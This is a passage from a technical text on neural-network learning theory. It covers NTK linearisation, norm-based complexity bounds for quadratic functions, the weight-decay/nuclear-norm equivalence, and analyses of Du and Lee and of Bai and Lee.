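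Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that the approximation holds again if training either penalises the squared distance from initialisation or uses label smoothing, which gives every class a positive probability. Both changes keep the best outputs finite. The network then differs from its linearised version by at most a constant times $(\log m)^k/\sqrt m$ at every input and throughout training, where $k$ depends on the architecture.

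Width alone does not guarantee a nearly linear network. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width together determine whether an infinitely wide network keeps its features fixed or changes them. The architecture also matters. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that a simplified form of attention, the central component of transformers, moves further from its NTK limit as width increases. It also cites Wenger and colleagues (2023) for the claim that NTK theory requires networks orders of magnitude wider than they are deep.

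Comparisons of predictions give similar results. *Position* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which Lee and colleagues trained convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR alongside their linearised versions. The two agreed early in training, and more closely at larger widths, but they agreed less closely as the features changed. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, found that adding a layer changed the error of a trained network and that of NTK regression in different ways. They also found that regression with a kernel that does not account for training gave errors very close to those of the NTK.

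Fine-tuning might seem a better fit for the theory, because a pretrained model already has useful features and often changes little. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the convergence results to pretrained starting weights, but only for sufficiently wide, fully connected networks. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, do not rely on width. They add a penalty $\frac\mu2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ that pulls the weights $\theta$ towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. After training time $t$, the distance moved is at most

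$$2L\,\|r(0)\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\mu t}}{\mu},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's outputs near $\theta_0$. The distance therefore never exceeds $2L\|r(0)\|/\mu$, whereas without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to $t$. Their bound on the difference between the fine-tuned and linearised models is weaker. It keeps growing with training time and stays positive even for a model that is exactly linear in its weights. A strong penalty also has a cost, since it can stop the model from adapting to the new task.

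The gap can be large when the features change. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares a network that predicts critical temperatures of materials with regression on its NTK, computed before and after training. The network's error was 2.11 K, compared with 21.7 K for the kernel from the starting weights and 2.24 K for the kernel from the trained weights. The final predictor is therefore close to linear in the gradients at the trained weights, but training on the labels shaped those gradients. The bound with $\operatorname{trace}(K)$ covers only the starting kernel. In the expansion around $W_0$, the quadratic part is the first term that lets the gradients change during training.

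## Quadratic functions and the norm of their matrix

For a target that is the square of a linear function, the bound for a network's linear part can stay vacuous until $n$ is of order $d^2$. A class of quadratic functions $x^\top Mx$, where $M$ is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix, can have a useful bound once $n$ is a moderate multiple of $d$, but only under the right limit on the norm of $M$.

### Two norms for the same function

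A quadratic function of $x$ is a linear function of the matrix $xx^\top$, whose entries are the products $x_jx_k$:

$$x^\top Mx=\sum_{j,k}M_{jk}x_jx_k=\langle M,xx^\top\rangle.$$

The quadratic function $x^\top Mx$ is the inner product of $M$ and $xx^\top$, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries. The derivation for linear functions therefore applies with $xx^\top$ in place of $x$. If a norm of $M$ is at most $B$, the complexity is $B/n$ times the expected dual norm of the signed sum $Z=\sum_i\sigma_ix_ix_i^\top$.

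The Frobenius norm is its own dual, and $\|xx^\top\|_F=\|x\|^2$. The cross terms cancel as they did for vectors, which gives

$$R_S(\|M\|_F\le B)=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\|Z\|_F\ \le\ \frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^4}.$$

By Khintchine's inequality, the complexity is at least 71% of this bound. A kernel method with the kernel $(x^\top z)^2$ uses the same class, since this kernel is the inner product of $xx^\top$ and $zz^\top$.

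The dual of the nuclear norm is the operator norm. To see this, write $M=\sum_j\mu_ju_ju_j^\top$ with unit eigenvectors $u_j$. Then $\langle M,Z\rangle=\sum_j\mu_j\,u_j^\top Zu_j$, which is at most $\sum_j|\mu_j|$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $Z$. Equality holds when $M$ puts all its weight on the matching eigenvector, with the right sign. Hence

$$R_S(\|M\|_{\rm nuc}\le B)=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\|Z\|_{\rm op}.$$

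A matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue has the same operator and Frobenius norms, while a matrix with $d$ eigenvalues of equal size has a Frobenius norm $\sqrt d$ times its operator norm. For the same $B$, limiting the nuclear norm instead of the Frobenius norm can therefore reduce the complexity by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$.

If the $n$ inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, $Z$ has $n$ eigenvalues equal to $\pm1$ for any choice of signs, and the rest are zero. The complexity is then $B/\sqrt n$ under the Frobenius limit and $B/n$ under the nuclear limit. If all inputs are identical, $Z$ has at most one nonzero eigenvalue and the two complexities are equal.

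### Controlling the largest eigenvalue

The Frobenius bound was easy because the mean of $\|Z\|_F^2$ is a sum of $n$ terms. The operator norm doesn't come from an inner product, so it needs a different argument. The relevant quantity is the matrix variance

$$s=\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n(x_ix_i^\top)^2\Big\|_{\rm op}=\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2x_ix_i^\top\Big\|_{\rm op}.$$

*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) proves that

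$$\mathbb E\,\lambda_{\max}(Z)\le\sqrt{2s\ln d},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The same bound holds for the operator norm with $\ln(2d)$ in place of $\ln d$, because the most negative eigenvalue could also be the largest in absolute value.

The proof resembles that of Massart's lemma. For any $\theta>0$, the number $e^{\theta\lambda_{\max}(Z)}$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix exponential $e^{\theta Z}$, so it is at most the trace. Jensen's inequality then gives $\mathbb E\lambda_{\max}(Z)\le\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb E\operatorname{trace}e^{\theta Z}$. Averaging over one random sign turns $e^{\theta\sigma_iA_i}$, with $A_i=x_ix_i^\top$, into $\cosh(\theta A_i)$, which is no larger than $e^{\theta^2A_i^2/2}$. For numbers, one would now multiply the factors. Matrices generally do not commute, and a theorem of Elliott Lieb on the trace of exponentials replaces that step. The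 trace is then at most $d\,e^{\theta^2s/2}$, so

$$\mathbb E\,\lambda_{\max}(Z)\le\frac{\ln d}\theta+\frac{\theta s}2,$$

and $\theta=\sqrt{2\ln d/s}$ gives the result. The logarithm comes from bounding a trace by $d$ times its largest eigenvalue. *The Expected Norm of a Sum of Independent Random Matrices* (2015) has a more elementary proof, which bounds the norm through the trace of a high power of $Z$.

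The trace of $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2x_ix_i^\top$ is $\sum_i\|x_i\|^4$, so $s$ lies between $\frac1d\sum_i\|x_i\|^4$ and $\sum_i\|x_i\|^4$. It equals the upper bound only if all the inputs lie on one line, and the lower bound if they are spread evenly over all directions. Because the mean of $\|Z\|_{\rm op}^2$ is at least $s$, the matrix variance $s$ determines the size of the signed sum up to the logarithmic factor.

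### Why weight decay limits the nuclear norm

Consider a network with $m$ hidden units, the activation $\varphi(z)=z^2$ and all output weights equal to 1. If $W$ is the matrix whose rows are the hidden weights $w_j$, then

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m(w_j^\top x)^2=\|Wx\|^2=x^\top W^\top Wx.$$

So $M=W^\top W$. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which makes its nuclear norm equal to its trace, and the trace of $W^\top W$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$:

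$$\|M\|_{\rm nuc}=\|W\|_F^2.$$

The nuclear norm does not depend explicitly on the width, so a network with ten units has the same norm as one with ten million if their squared weights have the same sum.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step. For gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding $\frac\lambda2\|W\|_F^2$ to the training loss, which equals $\frac\lambda2\|M\|_{\rm nuc}$. If $m\ge d$, every symmetric matrix $M$ without negative eigenvalues equals $W^\top W$ for some $W$. Minimising the penalised loss over $W$ therefore gives the same minimum as minimising the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty over such $M$, which is a convex problem whenever the loss is convex in the prediction. Du and Lee (2018) used this equivalence to study training and generalisation in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*.

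Du and Lee prove that for $m\ge d$ every local minimum of the penalised loss is global, and that at every other stationary point the loss curves downward in some direction. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) had proved this for squared error. Du and Lee also treat narrower networks with $m(m+1)/2>n$, after adding an arbitrarily small random quadratic term to the loss. For $n=10{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000$, this lowers the required width from 1,000 to 141.

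Reaching a global minimum does not guarantee a small test error. In the experiments of *Theoretical insights*, sufficiently wide networks with squared activations also fitted 100 random labels exactly, on random inputs in 20 dimensions. The generalisation bound has to rely on the norm, which weight decay limits for any labels. The penalised loss at the global minimum is no larger than at $W=0$, where the logistic loss is $\ln2$, so $\|W\|_F^2\le2\ln2/\lambda\approx1.39/\lambda$. If we fix $\lambda$ before seeing the data, the networks that satisfy this inequality form a class that does not depend on the data.

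A matrix with one eigenvalue of 1 and a matrix with a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 both have Frobenius norm 1, but their nuclear norms are 1 and 10. Ridge regression on the products $x_jx_k$ penalises $\|M\|_F^2$, so it penalises both matrices equally. Weight decay favours the matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue, just as an $\ell_1$ penalty on a vector favours few nonzero coordinates.

In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) also find this difference from kernel methods and describe the result as a preference for solutions that a narrower network could represent. They predict the exact error of such networks in high dimensions and find that the test error at the global minimum does not depend on the width once $m\ge d$. Their network divides its output by $\sqrt m$, so the penalty must be rescaled when the width changes. The result extends to output weights of $\pm1$ if there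 are at least $d$ units of each sign. The positive and negative units can then partly cancel in $M$, so $\|M\|_{\rm nuc}\le\|W\|_F^2$, with equality when the weights have the smallest $\|W\|_F$ that produces a given $M$.

*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves a similar result for two-layer linear networks, where weight decay on both layers amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the product of their weight matrices. The equivalence changes if a network with squared activations also trains its output weights $a_j$, because each term $a_j(w_j^\top x)^2$ is cubic in the weights. The nuclear norm of $M$ is then at most $0.385\,T^{3/2}$, where $T$ is the sum of all squared weights in both layers, so weight decay still limits the norm but no longer in direct proportion.

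### Du and Lee's generalisation bounds

Let $\rho$ be the largest Frobenius norm that $W$ may have. Du and Lee's general bound, their Theorem 5.2, is

$$R_S\big(\|W\|_F\le\rho\big)\le\frac{\rho^2\sqrt{2s\ln d}}n.$$

The proof starts with a single hidden unit of norm at most 1, for which $M=ww^\top$. The best correlation with a string of signs is then

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le1}\sum_i\sigma_i(w^\top x_i)^2=\sup_{\|w\|\le1}w^\top Zw,$$

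which is $\lambda_{\max}(Z)$, or 0 if every eigenvalue of $Z$ is negative. For more units, the eigendecomposition writes $M$ as a sum of terms $\mu_ju_ju_j^\top$ with $\mu_j\ge0$ and $\sum_j\mu_j\le\rho^2$. The function is therefore $\rho^2$ times an average of single-unit functions and possibly the zero function. Averaging functions cannot raise the best correlation above that of the best one, so taking all such averages leaves the complexity unchanged. Multiplying by $\rho^2$ and applying the matrix bound finishes the proof.

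The proof has two small errors. It replaces the supremum with the operator norm of $Z$, which can be larger, and then applies a theorem about the largest eigenvalue. The resulting bound is still right because the supremum involves only the largest eigenvalue, except that allowing for the case where all eigenvalues are negative changes $\ln d$ to $\ln(d+1)$. The proof also scales by the limit on $\|W\|_F$ instead of its square, but the final formula is correct.

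For inputs of norm at most $b$, the matrix variance is at most $nb^4$. Du and Lee obtain

$$R_S\le\rho^2b^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}n}.$$

This bound is weaker than the Frobenius bound, because $\|M\|_F\le\|M\|_{\rm nuc}\le\rho^2$ and so the same class has complexity at most $\rho^2b^2/\sqrt n$, without the logarithm. The estimate $s\le nb^4$ allows for inputs that all lie on one line, and for such inputs the nuclear norm has no advantage.

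The advantage appears when the inputs are spread out. Standard Gaussian inputs have norm about $\sqrt d$, so putting $b^2=d$ into the bound for bounded inputs gives $\rho^2d\sqrt{2\ln d/n}$, which requires more than $d^2$ examples to be useful. The actual matrix variance is much smaller than $nd^2$, because the mean of $\|x\|^2xx^\top$ is $(d+2)I$. Du and Lee cite a lemma from *Theoretical insights* by which $s\le Cnd$ with probability at least $1-C/d$, for a constant $C$ and $n\ge d\ln d$. From this they conclude that

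$$R_S\le C\rho^2\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

This result, their Corollary 4.1, lowers the required number of examples from order $d^2$ to order $d$. They add that sample size and input dimension are often of the same order in practice. In that case, though, the bound stays at a constant times $\rho^2$ no matter how large the sample is.

They apply the result to a target that needs only $k_0$ hidden units, each with weights of norm at most $c$. The number of units $m$ in the trained network can be much larger. The target has $\|W\|_F^2\le k_0c^2$, so with an $L$-Lipschitz loss a gap of $\varepsilon$ requires

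$$n\ge\frac{C^2L^2c^4\,d\,k_0^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, whatever $m$ is. This assumes that the trained network's norm is no larger than the target's. A minimum of the penalised loss satisfies that condition if the target has zero training loss. Otherwise $\|W\|_F^2$ can exceed the target's value by up to $2/\lambda$ times the target's training loss.

The factor $k_0^2$ arises partly because outputs grow with $k_0$. If the $k_0$ weight vectors are orthogonal and have norm $c$, the output on Gaussian inputs has standard deviation $c^2\sqrt{2k_0}$. If we hold this standard deviation fixed, $c^4$ is proportional to $1/k_0$, so the required sample size grows like $dk_0$, the number of weights in the $k_0$ active units.

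### The logarithm in the Gaussian bound

Corollary 4.1 omits the $\ln d$ that appears in Theorem 5.2. The proof of the corollary only substitutes $s\le Cnd$ into the theorem, which gives a bound of order $\rho^2\sqrt{d\ln d/n}$. The missing factor grows with $d$, so a constant cannot absorb it. The corollary's rate is still correct for Gaussian inputs and follows from a sharper result on random matrices.

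Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, recall that the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over $n\ge d$ standard Gaussian inputs typically differs from the identity by at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ in operator norm. To apply this to $Z$, we fix the signs $\sigma_i$ and split the inputs into two groups by sign. Each group usually has about $n/2$ inputs, and its sum of $x_ix_i^\top$ differs from its expectation by order $\sqrt{nd}$ in operator norm. The two expectations are multiples of the identity, and they nearly cancel in $Z$ because the group sizes differ by only about $\sqrt n$. The operator norm of $Z$ is therefore of order $\sqrt{nd}$, and dividing by $n$ gives $\sqrt{d/n}$.

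The proof of the cited result avoids the logarithm by covering the unit sphere with at most $9^d$ points, a number whose logarithm is at most about $2.2d$. For each point $w$, the average of $(w^\top x_i)^2$ concentrates around its mean. The argument only has to cover the $d$-dimensional directions $w$, not the whole space of matrices, because the supremum over the nuclear ball is attained at a single direction.

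For other inputs, the logarithm in Theorem 5.2 can be necessary. Suppose each input is $\sqrt d$ times a coordinate unit vector and each coordinate occurs $n/d$ times. These inputs have norm $\sqrt d$, the average of $xx^\top$ is the identity, and $s=nd$, almost the same as for Gaussian inputs. But $Z$ is diagonal, and its $d$ diagonal entries are independent random walks, each nearly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt{nd}$. The largest eigenvalue is the maximum of these entries, which grows like $\sqrt{2nd\ln d}$. At $d=1{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the complexity with $\rho=1$ is about $3.2\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with about $2\sqrt{d/n}$ for Gaussian inputs and $3.7\sqrt{d/n}$ from the theorem.

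*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* relates this difference to how much the matrices in the sum commute. Diagonal matrices commute, and the logarithm appears for them. When matrices commute less, cancellations can remove the logarithm, but no simple formula is known for predicting when.

Koltchinskii and Lounici's main theorem also covers Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. It replaces $d$ with the effective rank, $\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma)/\|\Sigma\|_{\rm op}$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance matrix. If the effective rank is at most $n$, the two complexities are of order

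$$\text{nuclear: }\ B\sqrt{\frac{\|\Sigma\|_{\rm op}\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma)}n},\qquad\text{Frobenius: }\ \frac{B\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Ignoring constants, the ratio of the complexity under the Frobenius limit to that under the nuclear limit is the square root of the effective rank. In the earlier example with 20 strong directions of total variance 1, almost a million weak ones of total variance 20, and $n=10{,}000$, the effective rank is $21/0.05=420$ if the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances within each group. Again ignoring constants, the complexity is $0.21B$ under the Frobenius limit and $0.010B$ under the nuclear limit, although the inputs have a million coordinates.

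### A comparison at d = 1,000

The table compares the bounds for $d=1{,}000$, $n=1{,}000{,}000$, standard Gaussian inputs and a norm limit of 1. The parameter-counting figure is based on the $d(d+1)/2=500{,}500$ free entries of $M$. Both this figure and the first row ignore constants.

| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limit, Gaussian rate | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.03 |
| Nuclear limit, Theorem 5.2 with $s=nd$ | $\sqrt{2d\ln d/n}$ | 0.12 |
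| Parameter counting | $\sqrt{d(d+1)/(2n)}$ | 0.71 |
| Frobenius limit | $d/\sqrt n$ | 1.0 |
| Nuclear limit, bounded inputs with $b^2=d$ | $d\sqrt{2\ln d/n}$ | 3.7 |

The true complexity under the nuclear limit is about 0.06. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, $Z/\sqrt n$ behaves like a symmetric matrix whose off-diagonal entries are independent with variance 1, so its operator norm is close to $2\sqrt d$.

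The Frobenius bound is larger than the parameter-counting bound here, so limiting the norm does not always give a better bound. Both require $n$ of order $d^2$. The Frobenius norm weights all the products $x_jx_k$ equally, and Gaussian inputs spread their variance evenly over those products, so the class is as hard to learn as linear functions on inputs with independent coordinates.

Equal limits on different norms do not make the outputs equally large, however. On standard Gaussian inputs, $x^\top Mx$ has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\|M\|_F$, so the Frobenius norm is the fairer measure of how much a function varies. Suppose $\|M\|_F=1$ and $M$ has $q$ nonzero eigenvalues of equal size. Then its nuclear norm is $\sqrt q$ and the bound is $\sqrt{qd/n}$, which equals 0.03 for $q=1$, 0.10 for $q=10$ and 0.32 for $q=100$. The bound reaches the parameter-counting value of 0.71 at about $q=500$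 and the Frobenius value at $q=1{,}000$. The nuclear limit therefore helps with targets that depend on a few directions, but weight decay cannot make a full-rank target easier to learn.

### Why contraction gives a worse bound for squares

It is tempting to avoid matrices altogether. The square $(w^\top x)^2$ is a function of $w^\top x$, so the contraction rule could turn the bound for linear functions into one for squares. For $\|w\|\le1$ and inputs of norm about $\sqrt d$, the value of $w^\top x$ lies between about $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$. On that range, the square has slope at most $2\sqrt d$. The linear functions have complexity at most $\sqrt{d/n}$, so contraction gives

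$$2\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{\frac dn}=\frac{2d}{\sqrt n}.$$

In the example this is 2.0, about 32 times the true value of 0.06. The extra factor of $\sqrt d$ arises because contraction applies the largest slope, $2\sqrt d$, to every example at once. The slope reaches $2\sqrt d$ at an example only if $w$ points along that example. Gaussian inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the same $w$ gives values of about 1 on almost all the others, where the slope is about 2.

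Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, encountered this problem in learning a linear classifier from data that an adversary has partly replaced. The algorithm, from earlier work by Awasthi, Balcan and Long, keeps a current guess $u$ and works with examples in a band $|u^\top x|\le b$. It removes outliers by giving the examples weights that keep the average of $(w^\top x)^2$ small for every $w$ within distance $r$ of $u$. For this step to succeed, the clean examples have to satisfy

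$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(w^\top x_i)^2\le c\,(b^2+r^2)$$

for all such $w$ and some constant $c$. The original proof used the pseudo-dimension and needed about $d^3$ examples. Contraction gives a deviation of order $brd/\sqrt n$ and so requires about $d^2$.

Shen reduced the required $n$ to about $d$ by bounding the largest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_ix_ix_i^\top$. In the decomposition $w^\top x=u^\top x+(w-u)^\top x$, the first term has size at most $b$, and the average square of the second is at most $r^2$ times that eigenvalue. A matrix Chernoff bound controls the eigenvalue. If independent matrices have eigenvalues between $0$ and $\Lambda$, and their expected sum has largest eigenvalue $\mu$, then the largest eigenvalue of their sum exceeds $2\mu$ with probability at most $d\,(e/4)^{\mu/\Lambda}$. Here $\mu$ is of order $n$ and $\Lambda$ is of order $d$ up to logarithms, so $n$ only has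 to exceed $d$ by logarithmic factors.

Shen leaves open whether a more careful use of Rademacher complexity could give the same result. For bounded inputs it can, by an approach that Koltchinskii and Lounici trace to Mark Rudelson. Let $\|x\|\le b$ from now on, let the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E\,xx^\top$ be 1, and let $a$ be the expected largest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_ix_ix_i^\top$. Since $(xx^\top)^2=\|x\|^2xx^\top$, the matrix variance is at most $b^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\sum_ix_ix_i^\top$. Symmetrisation and the matrix bound then give, up to the change from $\ln d$ to $\ln(d+1)$,

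$$a\le1+2\sqrt{\frac{2b^2a\ln d}n}.$$

With $n=8b^2\ln d$, this inequality becomes $a\le1+\sqrt a$, so $a$ is at most 2.62. When $b^2$ is of order $d$, the required sample size is of order $d\ln d$, as with the Chernoff bound.

Another method also works with squares of linear functions, but uses a typical slope instead of the worst one. Koltchinskii and Lounici use a theorem of Mendelson that bounds the largest deviation of an average of squares by approximating the class more and more finely. The leading term of the bound is the complexity of the linear functions times their typical size on a random input. For standard Gaussian inputs, that size is about 1 for every unit vector $w$, so the bound is again of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

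## The quadratic part of a wide network

When gradient descent trains a wide network in the usual way, each hidden unit moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, so the linear part outweighs the quadratic part. Bai and Lee (2020), in *Beyond Linearization*, observe that this ranking holds for upper bounds on the two parts but not necessarily for their actual values. They construct weight changes for which the linear part nearly vanishes, so the network behaves like its quadratic part and the operator-norm argument for quadratic functions applies.

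### Random signs on the weight changes

Take the two-layer network with output weights $a_j=\pm1$, which stay fixed. Draw an independent fair sign $\epsilon_j$ for each hidden unit and replace its weight change $u_j$ with $\epsilon_ju_j$. The linear and quadratic parts become

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\varphi'(w_j^{0\top}x)\,\epsilon_j\,u_j^\top x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{2\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\varphi''(w_j^{0\top}x)\,\epsilon_j^2\,(u_j^\top x)^2.$$

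Since $\epsilon_j^2=1$, the quadratic part is the same for every choice of signs. The linear part averages to zero over the signs. The cross terms in its square also average to zero, so its mean square is only $\frac1m\sum_j\varphi'(w_j^{0\top}x)^2(u_j^\top x)^2$.

Suppose that every unit moves by $m^{-1/4}$, that the inputs have norm 1, and that the first three derivatives of $\varphi$ are at most 1 in absolute value. The mean square of the linear part is then at most $1/\sqrt m$, so its typical size is at most $m^{-1/4}$. The quadratic part can reach $1/2$ at any width, and the higher-order remainder is at most $m^{-1/4}/6$. The table gives the largest possible sizes at $m=10^8$, except for the last entry for the linear part, which is a typical size.

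| | Units move $m^{-1/2}$ | Units move $m^{-1/4}$ | Units move $m^{-1/4}$, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear part | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic part | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Higher-order terms | below $10^{-8}$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Larger steps alone are not enough, because without the signs (middle column) the linear part can reach 100, 200 times the largest possible size of the quadratic part. Bai and Lee credit the idea of randomising the weights to *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018), which used it to prove that a three-layer network can learn certain functions. Bai and Lee say it is unclear how many examples that paper's algorithm needs compared with the NTK.

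The Frobenius norm is a poor measure of these weight changes, because it grows like $m^{1/4}$. Bai and Lee use the $(2,4)$-norm instead,

$$\|U\|_{2,4}=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\|u_j\|^4\Big)^{1/4},$$

which equals 1 at every width if each unit moves by $m^{-1/4}$.

### Training with the signs

Bai and Lee minimise the training loss averaged over the signs, plus a penalty $\lambda\|U\|_{2,4}^8$. In practice, the algorithm can draw new signs at every step. The problem is not convex in $U$, but they prove that if the network is sufficiently wide, then wherever the gradient is zero and no direction curves downward, the loss is at most $(1+\gamma)$ times that of a chosen reference quadratic model, plus a small $\varepsilon$. At these points, $\|U\|_{2,4}$ is also within a constant factor of the reference model's norm.

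Let $U^*$ be the weight change of the reference model and $L^*$ its loss. Multiplying each unit's row of $U^*$ by a new random sign gives a direction in which to measure the curvature of the loss. At a point with zero gradient and loss $L$, the average of this curvature over the new signs is at most $-2(L-L^*)$, plus an error that vanishes as the width grows. If $L$ is clearly above $L^*$, the average is negative, so for at least one choice of signs the loss curves downward. Gradient descent with a little added noise escapes such points. It can use a learning rate of order $m^{1/4}$, whereas the analysis of the linear part requires one of order 1.

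### The complexity of the quadratic part

We write $q_U$ for the quadratic part and $Q_B$ for the class of all $q_U$ with $\|U\|_{2,4}\le B$. If the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, the contraction rule lets us drop the loss, so we only need to bound $R_S(Q_B)$.

For each hidden unit, define a signed feature matrix, in which $\sigma_i$ is the random sign of example $i$:

$$Z_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi''(w_j^{0\top}x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

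The square $(u_j^\top x)^2$ is the inner product of $u_ju_j^\top$ and $xx^\top$, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iq_U(x_i)=\frac1{2\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\langle Z_j,u_ju_j^\top\rangle.$$

With the activation $z^2$, the second derivative is constant and all units share one matrix. In general, each unit has its own.

The matrix $u_ju_j^\top$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $\|u_j\|^2$, which is therefore also its nuclear norm. By the duality of the nuclear and operator norms, each inner product is at most $\|Z_j\|_{\rm op}\|u_j\|^2$ in absolute value. Replacing each operator norm with the largest one gives

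$$\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_iq_U(x_i)\ \le\ \max_j\|Z_j\|_{\rm op}\cdot\frac1{2\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m\|u_j\|^2.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the numbers $\|u_j\|^2$ and a list of $m$ ones, bounds the last sum:

$$\sum_{j=1}^m\|u_j\|^2\ \le\ \sqrt m\,\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\|u_j\|^4\Big)^{1/2}\ \le\ \sqrt m\,B^2.$$

The factor $\sqrt m$ cancels, so

$$R_S(Q_B)\ \le\ \frac{B^2}2\,\mathbb E_\sigma\max_j\|Z_j\|_{\rm op}.$$

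This is Bai and Lee's Lemma 5, except that they have $B^2$ in place of $B^2/2$ and an additional $1/\sqrt n$, because they use a contraction rule with an extra factor of 2.

Taking the maximum over units is convenient, but it introduces a logarithm of the width. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly to the products $\|Z_j\|_{\rm op}\|u_j\|^2$ avoids this logarithm by replacing the maximum of the operator norms with their root mean square. If the limit were on the Frobenius norm, a single unit could account for all the movement, and the maximum would be unavoidable.

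### The bound on the gap and its data factor

The matrix variance argument for quadratic functions also controls $\|Z_j\|_{\rm op}$. Let all inputs have norm $C$, and let $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_ix_ix_i^\top$. The matrix variance of $Z_j$ is at most

$$\frac{C^2}n\,\max_i\varphi''(w_j^{0\top}x_i)^2\,\|\Sigma\|_{\rm op}.$$

Bai and Lee scale the starting weights so that $w_j^{0\top}x_i$ is a standard normal variable, and assume that $|\varphi''(t)|$ is at most a constant times $|t|$. The maximum then contributes only logarithms. Their Theorem 6 states that, for any trained weights with $\|U\|_{2,4}\le B$, the expected generalisation gap is at most of order

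$$\frac{C^2B^2M+1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{C^3B^3}{m^{1/4}}+\frac{d^2C^2B^2}{\sqrt m},\qquad M=\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb E\|\Sigma\|_{\rm op}}}C,$$

apart from logarithms. The losses in this gap are averages over the signs $\epsilon_j$, and the expectation is over the starting weights and the training data.

The data factor $M$ measures how unevenly the inputs spread over the $d$ directions. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ sum to $C^2$, so the largest one lies between $C^2/d$ and $C^2$, and $M$ lies between $1/\sqrt d$ and 1. It equals 1 if all inputs lie on one line. For inputs uniform on a sphere, or with independent random signs as coordinates, $M$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$ once $n\ge d$. If $n<d$, $\Sigma$ has at most $n$ nonzero eigenvalues, so $M$ is at least $1/\sqrt n$.

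The quantity $1/M^2$ is roughly the effective rank used for Gaussian inputs, so $M$ is about 0.05 in the example with a million coordinates and an effective rank of 420. A bound that used the Frobenius norm of $Z_j$ would have 1 in place of $M$ for any inputs.

The two terms that depend on $m$ bound the difference between the network and its quadratic part. The first comes from the higher-order terms and the second from what remains of the linear part. Bai and Lee's proof omits a square root in the second term, and restoring it would give $dCB/m^{1/4}$. A different argument shows that their result is still correct. The linear part averages to zero over the signs, and they assume that the second derivative of the loss is at most 1, so the linear part changes the average loss by at most half its mean square.

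### Three comparisons with the linear part

Setting the main term of the bound to $\varepsilon$ shows that the network needs about $C^4B^4M^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For a given target, only $B$ remains unknown.

Bai and Lee calculate $B^4$ for $\varphi(t)=\max(0,t)^3/6$, whose second derivative is ReLU, and the target $\alpha(\beta^\top x)^p$. They point every $u_j$ along $\beta$, so the quadratic part equals $(\beta^\top x)^2$ times a weighted sum of the fixed features $\max(0,w_j^{0\top}x)$. The weighted sum then only has to represent $\alpha(\beta^\top x)^{p-2}$. The features can do this for $p=3$ and for even $p$, which gives $B^4$ of order $p^3\alpha^2C^{2(p-2)}\|\beta\|^{2p}$.

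The next table compares sample sizes for a very wide network, up to constants and logarithms. The inputs are spread evenly, so $M$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. All entries are upper bounds except the one for the linear part on 2-XOR.

| Target | Quadratic part | Linear part |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha(\beta^\top x)^p$, inputs of norm 1 | $p^3\alpha^2\lVert\beta\rVert^{2p}/(d\varepsilon^2)$ | $p^2\alpha^2\lVert\beta\rVert^{2p}/\varepsilon^2$ |
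| Noisy 2-XOR | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | at least order $d^2$ |
| $x^\top Ax$ with $A$ of rank $r$ | $dr^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2r^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

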